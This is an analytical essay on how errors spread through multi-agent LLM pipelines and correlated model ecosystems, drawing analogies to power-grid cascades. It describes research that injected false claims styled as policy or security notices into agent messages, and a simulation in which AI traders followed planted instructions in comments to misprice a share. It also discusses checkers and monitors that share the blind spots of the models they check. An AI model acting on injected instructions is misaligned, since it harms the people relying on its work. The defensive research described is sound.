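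Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, counted repairs directly. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic gave the final answer. Barrak tried GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in different combinations of these roles. On AGIEval, a set of 263 questions based on standardised exams, the published figures imply these totals:

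| Planner | Answers proposed | Wrong proposals | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 526 | 213 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet | 789 | 106 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 58 | 57 |

Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. The published repair rates for later stages also look low. Claude as executor corrected a wrong answer in 10 per cent of cases, and the other combinations of model and role did so in 1 to 5 per cent. But they turned a correct answer into a wrong one in less than 2 per cent of cases.

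In the study, later stages corrected at least 61 per cent of the errors made by GPT-4o, the weakest planner. It made 213 wrong proposals, of which at most 84 led to wrong final answers. Reid and colleagues, however, cite the study as showing that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. The published repair rates are probably shares of all questions, including the many that the planner had already answered correctly.

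Gemini's errors were much more persistent, with almost as many wrong answers at the end as at the beginning. The questions Gemini got wrong may have been too hard for the other models too, or those models may have deferred to it. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

Barrak also compared simple pipelines with ones whose stages handed over their work in a fixed format. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on programming questions rose from 61 to 98 per cent with the fixed format. Most of that gain must have come from something other than better handoffs, perhaps different instructions. The planner worked first and received nothing from any other agent, yet it was wrong on only 4 per cent of these questions, compared with 46 per cent when Claude answered them outside a pipeline.

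### What an amplification of 17.2 means

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, covering six sets of tasks, five ways of organising the work, and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had equal computing budgets. The paper reports that errors were amplified by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents and 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator.

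Kim and colleagues define this trace-level amplification as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures between agents. They estimate it from the text that the agents produce during a run, and a single agent scores 1. The figure for independent teams doesn't mean that they failed 17 times as often as single agents. For whole tasks, the paper reports a ratio of team failures to single-agent failures of only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks and single agents 53 per cent, a ratio of 1.18.

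The teams in the main analysis by Kim and colleagues had at most four agents, so their failure rate could hardly have been 17.2 times that of a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a team that fails whenever any one of its agents makes an error. If the agents err independently and equally often, a team of n agents is at most n times as likely to fail as a single agent. With four agents that each err 5 per cent of the time, the team is 3.7 times as likely to fail.

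The 17.2 figure isn't evidence of contagion either, because the independent agents exchanged no messages. No agent read or built on another's mistakes. Mistakes entered the result through unchecked aggregation, in which a final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them.

The rates of particular mistakes are consistent with that interpretation. Independent agents left out information they had already established in 24 per cent of cases, within the range for single agents. Central coordination cut the rate to 8 per cent.

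The size of the 17.2 figure is hard to interpret. It is supposed to reflect coordination failures, but the paper counts no such failures among independent agents. Amplification on its own also did not significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams. The evidence that a coordinator catches mistakes is stronger than the evidence for any particular amplification factor.

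Teams did better than single agents on some tasks. In financial analysis, central coordination raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. One agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Making a wall took three steps, each dependent on the one before, so the agents spent much of their budget on messages. Averaged across all six sets of tasks, teams performed 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

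Links between AI systems let them divide labour and check each other's work, whereas a power line offers spare capacity. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes teams that kept improving as they grew to 128 agents. When one agent in such a team was broken, the group scored about as well as its healthy members would have on their own. But the broken agent published nothing, so this tested only the loss of an agent's work. An agent that published convincing falsehoods could do more harm, because the shared message system doesn't filter messages by quality.

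### The slower route through training data

One AI system can also pass a false statement to another without any live connection between them. The first model's text appears on the web, a company collects it as training data, and a second model trained on that data reproduces the mistake. Switching off the first model at that point would not remove the error from the second.

Most research on this route concerns a broader decline in quality. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that models became steadily worse when each generation trained on the output of earlier ones, an effect known as model collapse. Rare material tends to disappear early. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that reproduces this rate writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none does, and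 the successor trains on nothing else, the disease is lost to every later generation. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a similar mathematical result, in which each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the one before and the curve eventually narrows to a single point.

In these examples, synthetic data replaces all the real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that repeated replacement leads to collapse in a model of this kind. But a company can keep its old human-written data and add synthetic data to it. Some studies reviewed in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* found that errors then level off, while others argue that this only delays collapse.

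Recent work has focused on how much real data models need in training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a sufficiently high share keeps training stable. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, even 1 per cent qualitatively changes the result. But in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors built up in an artificial test even though 10 per cent of each round's data was fresh.

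These findings are compatible. Suppose each generation adds one unit of new error and inherits its predecessor's errors in proportion to the synthetic share of its data. If the real share is α, the total error approaches 1 ÷ α, which is 10 units when 10 per cent of the data is real and 100 units when 1 per cent is. With no real data, the error grows without limit. A little real data therefore prevents endless decline but still allows a lot of damage. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a worrying case in which human text keeps arriving but makes up a shrinking share of the total. In this simple model, the level at which errors would settle keeps rising as that share shrinks.

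Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* uses the term for performance that gets worse as more synthetic data enters training. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its errors are much larger than those of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By the second definition, a model can count as collapsed even if its errors have stopped growing.

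Companies can filter the synthetic data their models produce before training on it, and they can test the results. Such data has already helped language models improve. A general decline in model quality therefore seems less likely than the survival of particular errors that look like good text. A false claim that many AI systems have repeated would be especially hard to remove, because a filter that checked whether web pages agree would find many that repeat it.

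## Why similar AI models fail on the same cases

AI systems can also make the same mistake without passing it to one another, as when two employers use the same model and both reject a good applicant. This could affect many deployments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 per cent, so a flaw in one company's models could quickly reach every application built on them.

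Sharing a model concentrates mistakes on the same cases without changing their average number. Suppose ten hospitals use AI to check X-rays, and each hospital's system misses 2 per cent of fracture types. If the ten models are independent, about 18 per cent of types are missed by at least one hospital, but practically none by all ten. If the hospitals share one model, all ten miss the same 2 per cent and catch the rest.

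### Two employers and one ranking

The word monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop whose plants are all alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock like a crop disease.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. Human evaluators make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

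Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. In one standard model of ranking errors, the Mallows model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The average value of a firm's new employee is then:

| Firm's choice | Rival uses a human evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
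|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 2.241 | 2.228 |
| Algorithm | 2.279 | 2.237 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and their hires are worth 2.237 on average. If both had kept their human evaluators, the average would have been 2.241. The loss comes from the firm that hires second. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the second name on the shared list, who is worth 2.00 on average. With two human evaluators, the second firm evaluates the two remaining candidates independently, and its hire is worth 2.05 on average.

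The loss here is only 0.2 per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4 per cent in another example. They prove that under the Mallows model, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that causes a loss when firms share it. Under another common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and if the algorithm is much better than the human evaluators, the firms gain by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The bunching of mistakes is therefore more concerning than the small fall in average quality.

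### What an extra model adds

A user who doesn't trust one model can ask several and average their answers. This helps less when the models' errors are more closely correlated.

Suppose N models estimate the same quantity. Each model's error has variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. (This ρ is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. It has nothing to do with the spectral radius ρ(A) of a network.) The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

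[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes equally correlated errors by splitting each one into a part that all the models share, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that model, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². When the errors of N models are averaged, the specific parts tend to cancel, so their contribution to the variance shrinks as N grows. The shared part is the same in every model, so averaging can't reduce the variance below ρσ².

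Independent models would do better. The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for n gives the effective number of independent models:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 3 models count as | 10 models count as | Any number counts as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
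| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When the correlation between models (ρ) is 0, each model counts in full, as generators do when they fail independently. When ρ is positive, the effective number of independent models can't exceed 1/ρ. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models sorted software packages, and their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so they counted as roughly 1.6 independent opinions.

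The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every model overestimates by 10 per cent on every question, their average does too.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which covers 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more answer options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

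When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, were similar in size or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for these factors. On Helm, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while having two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

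Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as they were among Google's Gemini models.

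Some of this agreement may come from the test questions rather than a weakness in the models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and some questions have faulty answer keys. If several accurate models answer a mislabelled question correctly, they are all marked wrong. Faulty keys account for a larger share of the recorded errors of accurate models, because these models make few real mistakes. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each question was for the small models, and the correlation among the leading models hardly changed. That makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out faulty keys.

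Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain how training on the same data can lead models to make the same mistakes. Suppose one qualified job applicant in 500 has an unusual background, and several companies train models on the same 1,000 past applications. There is a 13.5 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 came from such a person. In that case, the data contain nothing to distinguish these applicants from unqualified ones, and every model may reject them. Training more models on the same data can't fix this. With 7,000 applications, the chance of missing the group falls below one in a million.

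Other mistakes come from random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Retraining on the same data can produce a model that gets right a case the first model got wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, the chance that every retrained model fails on a given case falls exponentially with the number of models. In practice the gain can be small. When Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a judge that differed only in these random choices, the second copy raised the effective number of judges by just 0.11.

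### Applicants whom every employer rejects

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also includes a simulation in which 20 models scored 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. At first, every employer advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When the employers used 20 different models, about 20 per cent received none. If all 20 had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75 per cent would have received none. Some of the 20 per cent left out by all 20 models may have been unsuited to the job.

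The results were different when each employer had one post to fill and applicants could choose between offers. Every post was filled, so a shared model didn't reduce the number of people hired. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Applying widely also mattered less, since applicants who tried 30 employers were about twice as likely to get a job as those who tried one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

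Among the arrangements that used AI, employers did worst when they all used the same model, since they hired fewer of the people whom human raters had scored highest. They did best when each used the newest model from a different company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their higher accuracy outweighed the reduced variety.

### Traders in a simulated market

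In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to trade a share in 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between the share's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. The researchers calculated how strongly each model's trades followed the gap and subtracted that part. They then measured how closely the rest of the models' trades moved together.

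More capable pairs of models had more closely correlated remainders, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over more models could not reduce this below 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models. Averaging even a very large number of such models would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

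The evidence that correlation rises with capability is weaker than it looks. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. The remainders also include sensible reactions to a price trend or an analyst's opinion, not just errors.

Ross and colleagues then simulated 100 rounds of trading in a share whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. AI traders all using the same model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. As AI traders replaced noise traders, the tracking error (the average distance between the price and the true value) fell steadily with each of the three models tested. In markets with only AI traders, it was between 1.3 and 2.1. The AI traders acted alike, but their information was sound, so together they pushed the price towards the true value.

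In another experiment, every AI trader received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Pricing got worse as the number of AI traders increased. With only AI traders, tracking error was five to seven times as high as in a market with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were neutral.

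The misinformation was a common cause, since it reached every trader directly. But each market contained only one AI model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have done better. A mixture probably would have failed too, because the comments misled all three models. The comments also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so some of the damage came from the traders following an instruction. The noise traders read nothing and couldn't be misled, so the AI traders could easily do worse than this benchmark.

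Real markets have many shares, and traders can profit by correcting mispriced ones. The simulation had one share and only three to five runs per condition. It shows that shared misinformation can turn AI traders from a stabilising influence into a harmful one, but its figures don't reliably indicate how large the effect would be in a real market.

### Forecasts by models and people

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

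That figure overstates how far the models share a flaw. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads have made no mistake, but their errors are perfectly correlated because both are off by half in the same direction after every toss. Any surprising event likewise pushes the errors of all reasonable forecasters in the same direction. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes", which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

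Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. After accounting for this, the estimated influence of the models was not statistically significant. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so this is weak evidence that none existed. Less experienced people may also rely on AI more than Metaculus forecasters, who are unusually skilled and whose combined forecasts were much more accurate than any model's.

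Before ChatGPT, people's average errors varied across five subject areas much as the models' did. For example, both greatly overestimated the likelihood of technological change. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but five subject areas are too few to establish this, and the resemblance disappeared in the later questions. If the models did learn them this way, asking one for a second opinion could reinforce a bias the person already has.

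### When a mix of models helps

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested three small open models on seven sets of questions. Sixteen identical agents that voted on an answer were right 65 per cent of the time, while two agents with different models and roles were right 68 per cent of the time. The figure for identical agents is an average over the three models, so the comparison doesn't show that a mix of models beats the best single model.

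Programs written by AI models also tend to fail on the same cases. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, combined three or five programs written for the same task and took the majority result. Voting achieved about 44 per cent of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given, and under 30 per cent when one model wrote all the programs.

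Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, compared mixtures of models with the best single model. They asked 15 open models for rough numerical estimates. Asking one model thirty times and averaging the answers reduced its error by only 1.7 per cent, because it made much the same mistake each time. Letting agents discuss their answers made them agree but hardly made them more accurate.

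Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams that each used only one of the five. But none of 4,928 possible mixtures did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. A mixture's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were. They didn't test leading commercial models or let the models reason at length, so the relative benefits of mixing models and using the most accurate one could differ in those cases.

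The variance formula helps explain these results. Suppose a user averages the answers of a strong model and a weaker one. If their errors are independent, the average beats the strong model alone as long as the weaker model's error variance is less than three times the strong model's. This limit falls to 1.7 times at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.2 times at 0.8, so models with more similar errors must be closer in quality for averaging to help.

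Adding weaker models to a vote can make it less accurate than the best model alone, even if the models fail independently. Three independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 97 per cent of the time. If two of them are right only 70 per cent of the time, the majority is correct 87 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern, with a vote among 15 models right 84 per cent of the time and the best model 91 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

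For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one of those 15 models had the right answer, so a good way of choosing between answers could get more questions right than a vote. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed about mixing models because variety helps only when the system can recognise the better answer, and hurts otherwise. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from one strong model often worked better than combining answers from models of unequal quality. A varied group has a clearer advantage in tasks such as programming, where tests can check each attempt.

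Hospitals and employers that decide separately don't average their answers, so using different models mainly reduces the risk that they all make the same mistake. If the ten hospitals replaced their shared model, which misses 2 per cent of fracture types, with different models that each miss 3 per cent, they would make 50 per cent more mistakes, but a patient could get a useful second opinion. A second hospital using the shared model would miss every type the first had missed, whereas two hospitals whose models erred independently would both miss only 0.09 per cent of types. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, however, both would miss about 1.5 per cent, and most of that benefit would be lost.

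## How grids contain cascades, and the AI counterparts

Lines and generators will always fail sometimes, so grid engineers concentrate on keeping one failure from causing the next. Most of their methods have a rough counterpart in AI deployments, though the AI versions are much newer and have been tested less.

### The N-1 rule and failover tests

To apply the N-1 criterion, control-room software simulates the loss of each important line and generator in turn and compares the resulting flows and voltages with their limits. It usually repeats this every few minutes. If one loss would overload something else, operators change which power stations run. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that a few areas also prepare for two losses at once, for example where lightning could strike a tower that carries two lines.

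The rule costs money because it leaves capacity unused on ordinary days, more than half of it in the earlier example of three lines into a city. Operators in Europe also have to rearrange the short-term power market's schedules to fit the real network, because the market sets them as if the network had no limits (Daví-Arderius and Graf, 2026, *Iberian Peninsula Blackout*).

A company can approximate the N-1 rule by removing each of its AI suppliers in turn. Suppose an insurer's assistant reaches providers A and B through one gateway, and both providers rent servers from the same cloud company.

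| What fails | Provider A | Provider B | Insurer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | Stops | Works | Runs on B |
| Provider B | Works | Stops | Runs on A |
| Gateway | Works | Works | Stops |
| Cloud company | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The insurer can test the first three rows itself by blocking its connections or switching off the gateway. It can't test the last, because blocking its own access to the cloud company doesn't show what would happen inside A and B. A grid operator can simulate such a loss because it has a model of the whole network. The insurer would have to ask its providers, and they don't always name their suppliers.

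A good test would also run at peak load, last long enough for retries to build up, and have someone read the backup model's answers. Netflix stayed available when Amazon's storage service failed in 2017. It had regularly switched off its own servers and had practised losing a whole cloud region. That is encouraging, but it is only one company, and a backup model, unlike a backup copy of a film, is not identical to the original.

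### Why Iberia passed its checks

The Iberian grid met the N-1 rule on the day it collapsed. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that Europe's regional coordination centres found no violations when they checked the plans for 28 April. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable on the evening of 27 April. The ENTSO-E Expert Panel's slides, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), report that the Spanish operator assessed the grid's security the next morning and decided it didn't need to replace the unit for the rest of the day.

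Red Eléctrica (2026), responding to the panel's final report, argues that the event went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. It counts at least nine incorrect disconnections of generation, which would make this an N-9 event. This defence depends on the nine being separate accidents, but in an overvoltage cascade one trip helps to cause the next. To the extent that this happened, the grid failed to survive the loss of one component, which is the failure the N-1 rule is meant to prevent.

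The calculation could miss this for two reasons. Albustami and Taha point out that standard N-1 software leaves out the settings of overvoltage relays inside power plants. Red Eléctrica says that its daily calculations always assume that generators follow the rules on voltage control, and some didn't. A failover plan has the same weakness if it assumes that a backup provider can deliver its advertised capacity.

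### Load shedding and rate limits

Automatic load shedding usually relies on frequency. When the frequency falls below a set level, relays disconnect a block of customers so that others can keep power, and they disconnect more at lower levels. Every relay on the grid measures almost the same frequency, so the relays can act together without instructions from a control room.

The method works if the relays cut enough load soon enough. In July 2021, a wildfire in southern France caused Iberia to separate from the rest of the European grid. The frequency dropped, relays shed load, and most of the peninsula kept its supply. ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, published the panel's conclusion that the defence plans had worked properly.

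In Ohio in 2003, load shedding produced different results in two neighbouring cities. Relays shed about 1,300 megawatts of load around Cleveland after the city lost its last links to the surrounding grid, but frequency kept falling and the remaining power stations disconnected to avoid damage. Parts of Toledo also lost power, but lines there reconnected automatically and restored most of the load.

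Load shedding was the wrong remedy for the rising voltage in April 2025. ENTSO-E now recommends updating defence plans to deal with fast voltage changes.

AI providers use rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens one customer can send in a given time. A rate limit stops a single runaway program from overloading the service. But it is based on each customer's use, not the strain on the service, so thousands of customers can together overload a provider while staying within their limits. The closer counterpart to load shedding is to monitor a sign of strain, such as queue length, and refuse the least important requests when the queue gets too long.

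Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute and receives 140, of which 50 are urgent. If it refuses 40 at random, about 14 of those will be urgent. It can avoid refusing any urgent requests by choosing the 40 from those that can wait.

The timing of refusals also matters for agents. If a task needs 20 model calls and the service refuses 5 per cent of calls at random, only 36 per cent of tasks finish without a refusal. If the service instead refuses 5 per cent of new tasks and serves every call from the rest, 95 per cent can finish. Refusing tasks at the start should also limit the backlog of half-finished tasks that kept the system overloaded in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

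The best evidence that shedding load works for AI services comes from recoveries, such as the one in June 2024 when OpenAI blocked all ChatGPT traffic. That was like cutting power to a whole city, so it is little evidence of how well a provider can rank requests. A provider could also rank them wrongly. Texas operators cut power to gas facilities that supplied power stations, and an AI service could similarly refuse a login check that seems minor but that urgent requests depend on.

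### Islanding and cutting off an agent

A grid can also contain a cascade by splitting, so that the failing part no longer draws on the rest. In 2003 automatic tripping split the eastern grid, without any operator choosing where. The same kind of tripping had spread the failure across Ohio, but these splits helped to stop it. The relays on two very long lines between Pennsylvania and New York had settings that made them trip easily, and they separated the two states early in the final break-up. In north-west Ontario, the loss of two lines along Lake Superior left customers connected to Manitoba and Minnesota, which spared them the blackout.

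Splitting a grid cuts off any power that one side was sending the other. When the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid, it lost about 3,700 megawatts of imports while it was already short of supply, and the rest of the grid was left with that much surplus generation. Planned islanding tries to avoid this by choosing boundaries within which generation and load roughly match.

A company can isolate a faulty AI agent by cancelling its credentials, stopping its workflow and holding back its recent output. Xing and Lin propose monitoring whole groups of agents for odd behaviour and using signals that can override an agent, halt it or return the system to an earlier safe state. They present this as an open research problem and report no tests.

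How far a company can do this depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. A company that runs every agent in a system can control all of them. If several companies' agents work together under agreed rules, no single company can control them all, and each can stop a partner's agent only if the rules allow it. On the open internet, there may be no central authority to appeal to.

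The agent that most needs isolating may also be the hardest to do without. In a star network, errors spread most widely from the manager, but the workers communicate only through it, so removing it stops the whole team. The company then needs staff or a simpler program to take over, as an electrical island needs its own generators.

Isolating an agent also doesn't undo what it has already passed on. If it gave three other agents the wrong address, the address stays in their messages and files after the agent stops.

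### Direct-current links and checked interfaces

A direct-current link has a converter station at each end. One turns alternating current into direct current, and the other turns it back into alternating current at the second grid's frequency. A controller sets how much power crosses. Two grids can therefore trade power without keeping their generators in step. But the converters are expensive, and the link supplies extra power in an emergency only if its controls allow it.

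Most of Quebec's grid runs at its own frequency and exchanges power with its neighbours largely through such links. In 2003 Quebec was on the same side of the split as New York and most of Ontario, yet most of the province kept its supply. Parts of Quebec did lose power, according to *The August 2003 Blackout*, a briefing paper from Canada's Library of Parliament. Some equipment near the border can run in step with a neighbouring grid, which may explain those outages. The links probably did much to protect the rest of the province, because a synchronous Quebec would have been exposed to the swings that broke up Ontario's grid.

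Spain's direct-current link to France shows the drawback of having a controller set the flow. Operators had set the link to carry a fixed amount of power to damp the oscillations, so it kept exporting for about three seconds after the last alternating-current lines to France opened, even though the peninsula was short of generation. The collapse was already well under way by then, so this probably made little difference.

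The AI counterpart is an interface that accepts only certain information and checks it. In the example of the airline's assistant and the payment agent, the assistant could fill in a form with the booking number, flight and refund due instead of writing a summary. Ordinary software could then compare the flight with the booking record and reject any refund larger than the fare. These checks would catch a wrong flight number, but not a false reason for the complaint. The form would also leave out anything it had no field for, such as the passenger's wish to travel a day later instead of getting a refund.

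Xing and Lin suggest similar checkpoints, where a planning agent accepts a model's output only if the model is confident enough and otherwise refers it to a person. Reid and colleagues warn that models frequently misstate their confidence, so it is safer to check against a booking record.

### Tracing claims from agent to agent

Xie and colleagues built a more general checkpoint that works on ordinary text. It intercepts each message between agents and uses a language model to split the message into separate claims. It then compares each claim with a lineage graph, which records where each earlier claim came from and whether it has been confirmed. The checkpoint passes claims that follow from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the checkpoint returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite.

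Many claims are neither confirmed nor contradicted, and the system handles them in one of three modes. Speed mode passes them on with a warning label. Balanced mode checks those from influential agents, such as the one that writes the final answer, against a knowledge base. Strict mode checks all of them.

The researchers planted one false claim in each run and checked whether it appeared in the finished work. They compared their system with agents that reviewed their own messages and with two existing guards: AGrail, which screens whole messages, and a control-flow guard, which restricts which agent may act next.

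| Defence | Runs free of the false claim | Runs both usable and free of it | Tokens per such run | Seconds per such run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

The two existing guards often kept the false claim out by stopping the work altogether, which is why so few of their runs were usable. In another part of the study, teams with no defence used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds per run, and only 2 per cent of those runs ended without the false claim. Speed mode therefore uses roughly three times as many tokens as no defence, and Strict mode nearly eight times as many.

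The paper's headline figure, that the system prevented final infection in at least 89 per cent of runs, is the average for Speed mode. That average includes runs with bare false claims, which rarely did much harm even without a defence. For claims worded to sound like company policy or an urgent security notice, the average is 86 per cent. The worst result was 58 per cent, for policy-style claims in LangGraph. With security notices in the same framework, all three modes scored 77 per cent, so the extra checking made no difference.

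Finding the errors wasn't enough. When the researchers kept Strict mode's checks but removed its power to block or return messages, only 3 per cent of runs ended free of the claim, though the runs still used about 35,000 tokens each. A team of agents needs a way to act on warnings, just as a grid needs relays or operators to act on alarms.

The results are good, but the test was narrow. It covered three frameworks and three sets of tasks, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. Xie and colleagues also built the knowledge base themselves. A company's own records might not contain the fact needed to refute a false claim, and the system would then let the claim through with a warning.

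### When the checker shares the weakness

The researchers supplied the false claims in that study, so the results don't show how well the system catches mistakes the models tend to make themselves. Such mistakes are harder to catch if the checker is a similar model.

Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions and another answers them again as a check. Each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent of questions, so the checker catches nine mistakes in ten. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested as judges, errors had a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, the share of questions on which both are wrong is

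0.1 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 6 per cent

and the checker catches only four mistakes in ten. The agreement of the two models would also make the other six look better supported.

Checking a model's output with a second model from another company may help a little, but evidence that doesn't come from a model should help more. Software can look up a booking, repeat a calculation or run a program's tests without sharing the model's blind spots. People can check claims too, though they are slow and tend to trust fluent text.

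### Standards, regional operators and inquiries

At the time of the 2003 blackout, nobody could compel American utilities to follow the industry's reliability rules. NERC, which the industry founded in 1968 after the Northeast blackout, relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. The U.S.-Canada Task Force concluded that this was no longer adequate. It called for mandatory and enforceable standards with government oversight, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). FacilitiesNet's *Joint U.S. Canadian Report Summarizes Action Taken to Prevent Blackouts* lists this among the Task Force's 46 recommendations.

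Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and NERC's standards became enforceable in 2007, with fines for violations. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) assessed progress on each recommendation.

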